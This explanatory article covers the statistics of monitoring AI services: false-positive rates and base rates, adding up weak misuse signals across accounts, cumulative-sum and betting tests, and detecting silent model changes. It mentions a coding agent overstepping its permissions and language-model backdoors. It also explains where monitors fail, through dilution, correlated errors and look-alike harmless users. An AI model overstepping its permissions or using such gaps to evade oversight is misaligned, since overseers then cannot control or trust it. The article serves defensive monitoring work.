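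Even without such quirks, 825 sessions are too few to establish a very low false-positive rate. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless examples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), which here is roughly 0.4%. To show that a monitor meets the first example's requirement of 1 in 105,000, an operator would have to run it on about 315,000 harmless requests without a false alarm.

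Testing on real traffic solves part of the problem, but harmful examples remain scarce. According to the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic tested a classifier that checks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

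A simple remedy is to measure recall and the false-positive rate on the test set and use Bayes' theorem to calculate precision at a realistic base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, reports precision this way. The result still depends on which base rate the researchers consider realistic. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of monitors for rogue agents, reports 60% precision for its best monitor at a base rate of 8.1%, which it calls realistic. With the same recall (95.4%) and false-positive rate (5.6%), precision would be 15% if 1 session in 100 were harmful and under 2% if 1 in 1,000 were.

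Balanced tests are still useful for choosing between monitors. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of AI tools that check citations, points out that ranking tools by precision gives the same order at every base rate, because the order depends only on the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. But the top-ranked tool may be unusable. At a base rate of 2%, about 24 of every 25 citations flagged by GPT-5.1 would be false alarms.

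### Estimating the base rate

Operators rarely know the true base rate, because they mostly investigate what their monitors flag. If reviewers confirm 95 harmful requests in a day, the monitor may have missed 5 others or 5,000.

Published counts may also use the wrong unit. *HALLMARK* cites a finding that 53 of 4,841 papers at a machine-learning conference, or about 1.1%, had faulty citations. For a tool that checks individual citations, the relevant rate is the share of citations that are faulty, which is much lower. If every paper had 50 references and each affected paper had one faulty reference, about 1 in 4,600 references would be faulty.

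User reports are an unreliable way to find rare harms. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to forbidden content. They note that people underreport many harms and that some users don't report content they were looking for. The second problem is probably worse for AI misuse, since the person who makes a harmful request has good reason not to report it.

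The most direct solution is to review a random sample of all traffic, including what the monitor didn't flag. This requires a large sample when harm is rare. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no harmful requests. An operator who found none could conclude only that the harm rate is probably below 0.03%, which is 30 times the true value.

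Pinterest makes sampling more efficient by choosing risky items more often. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score, and the chance of selection rises with the score and the number of views. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero. The estimate then corrects for the uneven selection. Applied to requests, where each one counts equally, it would be:

estimated base rate = Σ(yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ)

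Here yᵢ is 1 if sampled request i is harmful and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the probability that each draw selects it. A request that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much.

In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, making the risk score less accurate widened the margin of error by up to 63% but introduced almost no bias. Relying too heavily on the score made the estimate worse, because a few items with very low selection probabilities then dominated it.

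Harm that the monitor misses remains hard to measure. In the earlier example with a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor leaves about 9.9 million requests a day unflagged. If reviewers check 5,000 of these at random and find no harmful ones, the unflagged requests could still include almost 6,000 that are harmful, which would put the monitor's recall below 2%. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps only if the missed requests tend to have fairly high scores.

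The labels themselves also suffer from the base-rate problem. Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items, about half of the violations it finds are false. A standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, adjusts for this:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

In this formula, r and f are the labeller's own recall and false-positive rate. If the measured rate is 0.19%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%, the true rate is 0.1%. But if f were 0.15%, the true rate would be less than half of that. Small errors in f can distort the estimate, so Pinterest has people check a random part of the labelled sample.

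An operator estimating the base rate of harmful sessions or accounts has to sample whole sessions or accounts, because a sample of single requests would miss collective anomalies.

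## What adding up weak signals gains and loses

An account's requests can provide strong evidence together even if none of them would justify a flag alone. The statistical argument for adding up their scores rests on four assumptions:

- Each request carries a little evidence, so misuse scores slightly higher on average than harmless use.
- The errors in the scores are nearly independent, so a misleadingly high score on one request doesn't make another on the next request more likely.
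- The requests belong to one actor. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), for example, assumes that a provider can tie activity in different sessions to a stable identifier such as an account.
- Harmless actors resemble one another, so a single limit suits them all.

### The square-root gain

Suppose misuse scores δ higher on average than harmless use, and both kinds of score have a standard deviation of σ. The separation between them is δ/σ for a single request. If a monitor adds up n independent scores, the difference between the averages grows to nδ. The standard deviation grows only to σ√n, because some of the random errors cancel out. The separation becomes:

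nδ / (σ√n) = √n × δ/σ

With 100 requests, the separation is ten times as large as with one. Doubling that separation takes 400 requests in total. Averaging the scores gives the same separation as adding them up, because it divides both the difference and the standard deviation by the number of requests.

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) adds up weak signals within a single answer to detect backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker has trained into a model to appear only after a secret trigger. Many operators speed up a large model by having a small one propose the next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. When a backdoor activates, the large model usually rejects more proposals. A single rejection is very weak evidence, because rejections also happen in ordinary answers. The detector therefore computes the share of proposals accepted over the whole answer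 and compares it with the usual share.

### An example with a million accounts

Suppose a provider has 1 million accounts that each send 200 requests a month, and its monitor flags 1% of harmless requests. The owners of 100 of these accounts misuse the model, and the monitor flags 5% of their requests.

The misusing accounts produce about 1,000 flags and the harmless accounts about 2 million. Because misusing accounts are so rare, only about 0.05% of flags point to one.

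The provider could instead count the flags on each account. A harmless account gets 2 flags on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and a misusing account gets 10. Measured in harmless standard deviations, the separation is 0.4 for one request and 5.7 for 200, which is √200 times as much. The binomial distribution gives the results for different limits:

| Flags needed | Misusing accounts caught | False alarms | Precision |
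|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94 | about 16,000 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 79 | about 1,000 | 7% |
| 10 | 55 | about 40 | 58% |
| 12 | 30 | about 1 | 97% |

With a limit of 10 flags, precision is more than a thousand times higher than for single flags, even though the monitor classifies each request the same way. But the provider misses 45 of the 100 misusing accounts. It also learns only that an account is suspicious, so a reviewer still has to find out which of the 200 requests did harm.

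### Log-likelihood ratios

Counting flags works well when all accounts are equally active, but it can wrongly single out busy ones. If 1% of harmless requests are flagged, an account that sends 2,000 of them would get 20 flags on average, so a limit of 10 would nearly always mark that account as anomalous.

A more general method is to add up log-likelihood ratios. For each score xᵢ, the monitor compares how probable that score is under misuse and under harmless use:

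S = Σ log [ P(xᵢ | misuse) / P(xᵢ | harmless) ]

In the example, a flag adds ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.61. A request without a flag adds ln(0.95/0.99), or −0.04, so it takes about 39 unflagged requests to cancel one flag. The busy harmless account with 20 flags would total about −50, which is strong evidence of innocence.

An account with 10 flags in 200 requests has a total of 8.26, which multiplies the odds of misuse by e^8.26, or about 3,900. The odds were 1 to 9,999 before the monitor checked any requests, so the probability of misuse is now about 28%. It would be 67% with 11 flags and 91% with 12. The 58% precision in the table is an average over all accounts with 10 or more flags, and an account that just reaches the limit of 10 is probably harmless.

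As Donoho and Jin (2004) explain in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, a likelihood-ratio test is the best possible if the alternative to harmless behaviour is known exactly, but may fail if the operator specifies that alternative wrongly. A provider can estimate the 5% flag rate from confirmed cases of misuse, but the cases it hasn't found may look different.

### Harmless accounts that differ

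Now suppose that 1% of the harmless accounts, about 10,000, belong to people such as security researchers, whose legitimate requests also get flagged 5% of the time. With a limit of 10 flags, about 5,450 of these accounts become false alarms, in addition to the 40 from ordinary customers. This brings the total to about 5,500 and lowers precision from 58% to about 1%.

Raising the limit doesn't improve precision, because any limit flags the same share of researchers as of misusers, and researchers outnumber misusers 100 to 1. At 12 flags, the monitor would catch 30 misusing accounts and raise about 3,000 false alarms, so precision would still be about 1%. With more data, at 2,000 requests per account, the monitor could separate both groups almost perfectly from ordinary customers, but it still couldn't tell researchers from misusers.

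*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) proves a similar limit for campaigns in which a group of accounts collects a model's answers to train a rival. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like such a campaign appears in a share π of weeks. A test with a false-alarm rate of α can then detect the campaign at most α/π of the time. The same reasoning applies to single accounts. If 1% of harmless accounts behave exactly like misusing ones and the provider tolerates false alarms on 1 in 10,000 harmless accounts, it can catch at most 1% of the misusers.

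Khilar also tested this on real chat traffic. When a few accounts worked through a standard set of school maths problems, as a customer might do to evaluate a model, they triggered one detector in about 80% of weeks, about as often as a simulated copying campaign did. The test populations were small, and the simulated campaigns made up at least 14% of the accounts, so the detection rates may not carry over to a large provider. The two activities would probably still be hard to tell apart there, because both involve the same kinds of question.

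A provider that knows which accounts belong to researchers can give those accounts a separate baseline with a higher limit. This removes most false alarms but makes misuse within that group much harder to detect. Evidence of who authorised the work, which Snowflake's reviewers needed, may help more than additional request scores.

### Correlated signals

The square-root gain also depends on independent errors. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, then n scores reduce random error only as much as a smaller number of independent ones would. This number is the effective sample size:

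effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.05, 200 requests count as about 18 independent ones, so the separation in the example falls from 5.7 standard deviations to 1.7. The effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 20, so even 10,000 requests from the account would count as fewer than 20.

Requests from one account are often correlated because they share a topic, a language or a template. If a classifier mistakes a nurse's question about overdoses for a dangerous one, it will probably make the same mistake with the nurse's next question.

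Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated yes-or-no results, harmless accounts in the example would still get 2 flags on average. But with r = 0.05, about 6% of them would reach 10 flags, causing roughly 60,000 false alarms instead of 40.

If some harmless accounts have a higher flag rate than others, a flag on one request makes a flag on another request from the same account more likely, so differences between accounts create correlation within them. Adding the security researchers to the example creates a correlation of only about 0.0015, which reduces the effective sample size from 200 to about 153, but the number of false alarms grows from 40 to 5,500. The effective sample size doesn't reflect the scale of this increase because it describes the overall spread of the totals, and false alarms come from the few most extreme accounts. A provider therefore can't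 rely on a low average correlation and should also check how many harmless accounts exceed the limit.

Asking several models to score each request doesn't guarantee independent evidence either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine judges provided only as much evidence as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

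*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, making them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. A test that treated their votes as independent would understate the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85. Both results concern different models judging the same item, so they don't show how strongly one monitor's errors are correlated across requests. They suggest that using models from different companies isn't enough to make errors independent.

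Correlation can also make a monitor's test results look too good. One of Khilar's detectors raised no false alarms in 960 samples of harmless traffic. By the 3/n rule, that would put its false-alarm rate below about 0.3%. But the samples came from only 24 weeks, and samples from the same week share users and events. Counting weeks instead of samples raises the upper limit to about 12%.

### Dilution

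Adding up scores works poorly when the evidence is concentrated in a few requests. Suppose scores for harmless requests have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an account sends one seriously harmful request with a score of 6 among 199 ordinary ones. That request raises the account's average by 0.03. Averages of 200 harmless requests have a standard deviation of 0.07, so this increase is well within normal variation.

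The grave request would be easy to detect on its own. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, fewer than one in 200 million harmless requests would score 6 or more. Real scores tend to have longer tails, but a score this high would still be unusual. Averaging the scores discards the most useful evidence the monitor has.

### Sum, maximum and top-k

Instead of the sum, a monitor can use the account's highest score (the maximum) or add up only its k highest scores (top-k). Which works best depends on how the evidence is spread. In this table, each account sends 200 requests, which the monitor scores from 0 to 100:

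| Account | Sum | Maximum | Five highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: all requests score 5 | 1,000 | 5 | 25 |
| Harmless: one scores 60 by mistake, the rest 5 | 1,055 | 60 | 80 |
| Misuse: one grave request scores 95, the rest 5 | 1,090 | 95 | 115 |
| Misuse: five requests score 50, the rest 5 | 1,225 | 50 | 250 |
| Misuse: all requests score 10 | 2,000 | 10 | 50 |

If the sums of harmless accounts normally vary by a few hundred points, the sum detects only the account whose misuse raises every score slightly. The maximum detects the account with the grave request but ranks the other two misusing accounts below the harmless one with a scoring mistake. Using only the five highest scores clearly detects the account with five moderate requests and ranks the account with the grave request above the one with the mistake, but misses the account whose scores are all slightly raised.

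*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) gives mathematical conditions for choosing between the maximum score and the sum of squared scores. To detect a single unusual value among p independent scores, the sum of squares needs that value to be around p^(1/4) standard deviations, while the maximum needs only around √(2 ln p). With a million scores, these thresholds are about 32 and 5 standard deviations.

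The sum of squares is close to the best possible test if at least about √p of the p scores are raised, and the maximum is best if no more than about p^(1/4) are. Between these limits, neither test is as powerful as it could be. For 200 requests, the limits are about 14 and 4, but these are only a rough guide because the theory is for very large numbers of scores.

Donoho and Jin analyse a method for this middle range called higher criticism. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed comparing the share of significant results with the share that chance would produce:

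√n × (observed share − expected share) / √(expected share × (1 − expected share))

For an account with 10 flags in 200 requests and an expected share of 1%, the result is 5.7. The flag count in the million-account example is a test of this kind with a single fixed threshold. Higher criticism calculates the value for many thresholds and keeps the highest value. Donoho and Jin prove that, for large numbers of independent scores, it works wherever the likelihood-ratio test would, and it doesn't require information about how many scores are raised or by how much.

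Top-k scores are simpler, but the operator has to choose k. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, use a top-k score in a monitor that groups related requests from different accounts. The monitor passes a group to a language model for review if the group's k highest suspicion scores add up to more than a limit and at least k earlier requests score above a minimum. Several moderate signals can therefore trigger a review together. A single request that is suspicious enough triggers a review by itself, which protects the monitor against dilution.

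Dilution may also affect language models that read an account's whole history. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a model that read every message from all sessions with one that read only the 50 highest-ranked messages. The model that read every message lost about half its recall between an easier set of attacks and a set in which the harm was visible only across sessions. The full record fitted easily into the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), so missing text wasn't the cause. Of the methods tested, only selecting 50 messages kept its recall on both sets. Each set had only 54 scenarios and all the models came from one family, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

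*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) found a similar benefit from selection, using 336 test histories in which some users assembled harmful material over several sessions. A monitor that judged each session separately had a recall of 44.6%, compared with 72.0% for one that judged the 20 most suspicious messages across all of a user's sessions. A third method recorded which items on an expert's checklist of harmful components each session had produced, then combined the lists, so harmless sessions didn't reduce the total and a repeated component counted only once. Its recall was 75.0%, but if half the histories were attacks, its advantage over the 20-message monitor is about five cases and could be due to chance.

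Precision was 96.2% for separate sessions and 94.5% for the top 20. On a balanced test set, these figures correspond to false-positive rates of about 2% and 4%. At 4%, the million accounts in the example would produce about 40,000 false alarms. Selecting suspicious messages clearly improved recall, but the test doesn't show that the method would be precise enough for a large provider.

Some methods fall between an average and a maximum. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tests several on probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One is an average that gives higher scores more weight. Another computes the average in a moving window and keeps the highest value, which suits misuse that comes in bursts. If ten requests in a row each score 2 standard deviations too high, the average of 200 requests rises by only 1.4 of its own standard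 deviations, while the average of those ten rises by 6.3 of its own. But an account with 200 requests has 191 such windows, and the limit has to be higher to offset the extra chances of a false alarm.

### The cost of waiting

Adding up evidence takes time, and misuse continues in the meantime. If a misusing account in the example sends 20 requests a day, it takes ten days on average to reach 10 flags.

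Khilar uses a result by Abraham Wald to estimate the shortest possible detection delay. If D is the average log-likelihood ratio that each observation of misuse adds and α is the tolerated false-alarm rate, the best sequential test needs about ln(1/α)/D observations on average. In the example, D is 0.041 per request. With a limit of 1 false alarm per 10,000 harmless accounts, the test needs about 220 requests, or 11 days. If the monitor flagged only 2% of a misuser's requests instead of 5%, it would need about 2,350 requests, or almost four months. Even very weak signals eventually add up to enough evidence if they are independent, but the harm may be complete by then.

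*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, which set how long an operator waits after a signal before acting. It derives the optimal waiting time with dynamic programming, a method that accounts for how each decision affects later ones.

The optimal policy is hard to apply in many situations, so the study also develops a simpler "myopic" policy, based only on near-term costs. In simulations, the myopic policy performed better than other common policies, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals. The limit of 10 flags is an m-strike policy. It treats 10 flags in one day the same as 10 in a year, and doesn't factor in how much damage the account could do in the meantime.

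A simplified calculation shows how an operator could decide whether to wait one more day. Let p be the probability of misuse, L the cost of another day of misuse, C the cost of wrongly suspending a customer, and q the chance that another day's evidence would clear a harmless account. Waiting is worthwhile if:

p × L < (1 − p) × q × C

Suppose a day of misuse costs $100, a wrongful suspension costs $500 and q is 10%. For an account with 10 flags, p is 28%. Waiting is expected to cost $28 and save $36, so the provider should wait. With 11 flags, p is 67%. Waiting is then expected to cost $67 and save about $16, so the provider should suspend the account. If a day of misuse cost $10,000, the provider should suspend the account even at a much lower p.

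The best waiting time also depends on the threshold for single requests, because a lower threshold produces more flags per day but each flag is weaker evidence. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) finds that policies that adjust both the detector's settings and the waiting time have significantly lower costs than policies that keep the settings fixed.

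## Detecting a change in how a model behaves over time

A supplier can change a model without telling its customers. The supplier may retrain the model, compress it to save money, edit its system prompt or introduce a bug. Because a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, a customer must compare many outputs from before and after to detect a change. The unit of analysis is then a period of time, and the pattern is the distribution of outputs within it.

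### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose a model refuses 2% of requests, and an operator wants to know whether an update has raised this to 2.5%. A single refusal is very weak evidence, because it is only 1.25 times as likely after such a change as before it. The usual formula for the number of requests needed on each side is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which means the test reports a change in 5% of cases where there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, which means the test detects a real change of this size 80% of the time. The formula gives about 13,800 requests from before the update and the same number from after it.

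The number of requests needed falls roughly with the square of the difference between the rates, so large changes are much easier to detect. If refusals doubled from 2% to 4%, about 1,140 requests in each period would be enough.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots a measure over time and raises an alarm when a point falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the normal average. If a service handles 800 requests a day and refuses 2% of them, it refuses 16 a day on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, so the upper limit is 28. A rise to 2.5% moves the average to 20, which is still well below the limit, so the chart would take about a month on average to raise an alarm.

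Control charts are slow to detect small, lasting shifts because they judge each point separately. A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) adds up small deviations instead. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. After each new value xₜ, the monitor updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

It raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h. The operator usually sets k halfway between the normal average and the average after the smallest change worth detecting, which here is 18. Days with more than 18 refusals raise the total and days with fewer lower it. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up credit that would hide a later rise. With h at 20 and a change after day 3, the test might run like this:

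| Day | Refusals | Change in total | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 14 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | +4 | 4 |
| 5 | 19 | +1 | 5 |
| 6 | 23 | +5 | 10 |
| 7 | 17 | −1 | 9 |
| 8 | 25 | +7 | 16 |
| 9 | 21 | +3 | 19 |
| 10 | 24 | +6 | 25 (alarm) |

No single day came near the control chart's limit of 28. On average, these settings detect the rise to 2.5% in about 10 days and raise a false alarm roughly once every two years, slightly less often than the control chart does.

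*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) found a similar difference in records of escalator faults and repairs. The cumulative sum clearly showed a lasting shift by the 16th observation, while an ordinary control chart never raised an alarm.

Operators usually choose k and h by the average run length, which is the expected number of observations before an alarm. The documentation of the statistics company SAS recommends settings that make this number high while the process is normal and low after a shift. The operator has to decide in advance what size of shift matters, because a test tuned for small shifts is somewhat slower to detect large ones.

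### Many measures, checked every hour

If readings follow a bell curve, a chart with limits at three standard deviations raises a false alarm about once in 370 readings, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. For one measure checked daily, that is about one a year. But a large service might track 500 measures, such as refusals, answer length and tool errors for many groups of customers. Checking each one hourly, or 12,000 checks a day, would produce about 32 false alarms a day.

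An operator can raise the limit, require two extreme readings in a row, or use a cumulative sum. All three take longer to detect a large shift. The table gives approximate results for 500 measures, assuming that readings follow a bell curve and are independent from hour to hour:

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms | Average delay, shift of 2 standard deviations | Average delay, shift of 3 standard deviations |
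|---|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 3 standard deviations | 32 a day | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| One reading beyond 4.7 standard deviations | 1 a month | 12 days | 22 hours |
| Two in a row beyond 3, on the same side | 1 every three weeks | 46 hours | 6 hours |
| Cumulative sum, k = 1 and h = 5.9 standard deviations from normal | 1 a month | 7 hours | 3 hours |

The higher limit cuts false alarms by a factor of about 1,000 but takes 12 days to detect a shift that the original rule detects in 6 hours. The cumulative sum achieves the same reduction with almost no extra delay, because it uses all the readings since the shift began.

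In practice, measurements are rarely independent from hour to hour. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that without independence, a test with a false-alarm rate of α per check is only guaranteed to average about 1/(2α) checks before a false alarm. For the three-standard-deviation limit, that is about 185 checks, compared with 370 when measurements are independent.

*KAISEN* (2026), a method for checking whether medical risk models stay fair to different groups of patients, measured how stricter thresholds affect detection. In one set of six test runs, raising a cumulative-sum threshold from 4 to 6 to 8 standard deviations increased the average detection delay from 1.25 to 1.75 to 5.25 time windows. The test detected four of the six changes at every threshold. Six runs are too few for precise estimates, and medical risk scores may vary less than a language model's answers.

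### Tests that stay valid when checked continuously

Checking one measure repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking many measures does. A test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the operator fixes the sample size in advance and runs the test once. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated such a test on a moving window after each new observation, which he describes as common industry practice. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing changed.

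Some sequential tests remain valid however often the operator checks them. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with $1 and stakes it on each new observation, at odds that would make the bets exactly fair if the claim were true. To test for a rise in refusals from 2% to 2.5%, the monitor multiplies the money by 0.025/0.02 = 1.25 after each refusal and by 0.975/0.98 ≈ 0.995 after each answer. If the true rate is still 2%, the expected multiplier is:

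0.02 × 1.25 + 0.98 × (0.975/0.98) = 1

A bettor who starts with $1, plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm at $20 and have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, even if it checks after every request. If the rate has already risen to 2.5% when the test starts, the money reaches $20 after about 5,100 requests on average.

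These bets use the likelihood ratios from the previous section, but multiply them instead of adding their logarithms. The bettor loses money while the model behaves normally, which delays detection. After 10,000 requests at the normal rate, the dollar has typically shrunk to less than a cent, and it takes thousands of extra requests to win that back once the model changes. A cumulative sum avoids this delay by never falling below zero, but it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. It therefore limits only how often false alarms occur, whereas the betting test limits the chance of ever raising one.

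Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed an early betting test for language models. It works in four steps:

1. The test sends the same prompts to the original model and the current one.
2. A scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.
3. A small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, places a bet on how the next ones will differ.
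4. The test reports a change once the money reaches $20.

The network removes the need to specify the expected change in advance. The test also has a tolerance setting, which reduces the winnings from each bet so that differences below a chosen size don't trigger an alarm. Without this setting, the test would flag changes too small to matter once it had enough data.

To evaluate the test, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. It flagged unchanged models less than 5% of the time. The test needs a program that can score the behaviour being monitored, which is hard to build for behaviours such as deception. It also isn't designed to find backdoors, because ordinary prompts would never activate them.

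### Comparing the text itself

A test based on refusals or toxicity misses changes that affect neither. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text directly, and later methods use their test as a standard of comparison. They collect several answers to each of about 25 prompts, from both a trusted copy of a model and the service under test. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which the two texts have the same character or token, so "cat" and "car" agree at two positions. They then calculate:

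distance = average agreement within the trusted answers + average agreement within the service's answers − 2 × average agreement between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, answers agree about as much between the sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. To see how large a distance chance could produce, the operator can repeatedly split all the answers at random into two sets and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original one, the operator counts the sets as different.

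With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five open models. Compression here means storing a model's parameters with fewer digits, and a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as the model's. Its power was much lower against the mildest compression.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company offers a model) that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Such a difference doesn't prove that the answers are worse, although a few endpoints' answers differed as much as a different model's would have. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested. All of Together AI's endpoints passed.

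*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It found that one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from the official ones on two sets of questions. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

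*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the test by Gao and colleagues every hour would cost about $146 a year per endpoint, compared with about $0.14 for its own method. This method sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of the top candidates for that token. The log probabilities contain more information than the token itself, but they fluctuate because of the rounding effects described earlier, so the method compares their averages over many requests.

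The researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, for example by training a model on a single extra conversation. Their method ranked an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the older test. The older test used only ten answers per prompt and most of the alterations were small, so the gap may be narrower for larger changes.

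They also checked 189 commercial endpoints hourly for over four months, a total of about 375,000 endpoint-hours. With a limit of three standard deviations, chance alone could have caused around 500 false alarms. They instead required a reading to be at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average and to meet a minimum size. This left 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights.

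Nobody has confirmed these changes. Two of the providers the researchers contacted declined to give details, and two others didn't reply. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through a large marketplace returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for log probabilities. The method looks for prompts where a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied, like "Queens" and "New York City" in the Feynman example. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but these produce sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so only one of the tokens then appears.

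To find such prompts, the method sends many very short ones three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of five prompts as a reference, then requests three new answers to each prompt at every check. When a prompt has two equally likely answers, three responses agree by chance a quarter of the time, but this happens for all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks. In a laboratory comparison, the method ranked changed models above unchanged ones 90% of the time for $2.20 a year, while the best competing text-only method reached 88% for $67.

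The researchers checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes, counting only those that lasted at least four days. A public changelog confirmed that one occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. The four-day rule excludes brief disturbances, but an operator who followed it would use the replacement model for at least four days before flagging the change.

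### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025:

- A routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a forthcoming, longer context window. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
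- A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. It affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.
- A compiler bug sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, and engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

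About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the routing error had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as earlier ones, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. The compiler bug was even less predictable, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic normally checks its systems with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups. These didn't detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still finish a test task correctly. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

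The routing error would have been hard to detect in overall averages. Suppose 5% of normal answers fail an evaluation, compared with 25% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises only from 5% to 5.16%, and detecting that takes almost 300,000 answers from before the error and as many from after it. If 16% are misrouted, about 940 from each period are enough. Engineers comparing the two types of server directly would need only about 50 answers from each. A monitor that keeps separate figures for each server type could therefore find such a fault weeks earlier.

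User reports didn't reveal the cause quickly either. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

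Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the misconfiguration and replaced the approximate method of picking likely tokens with an exact one. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and it now tests new releases for unexpected characters. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers and to build tools for investigating user complaints without compromising privacy.

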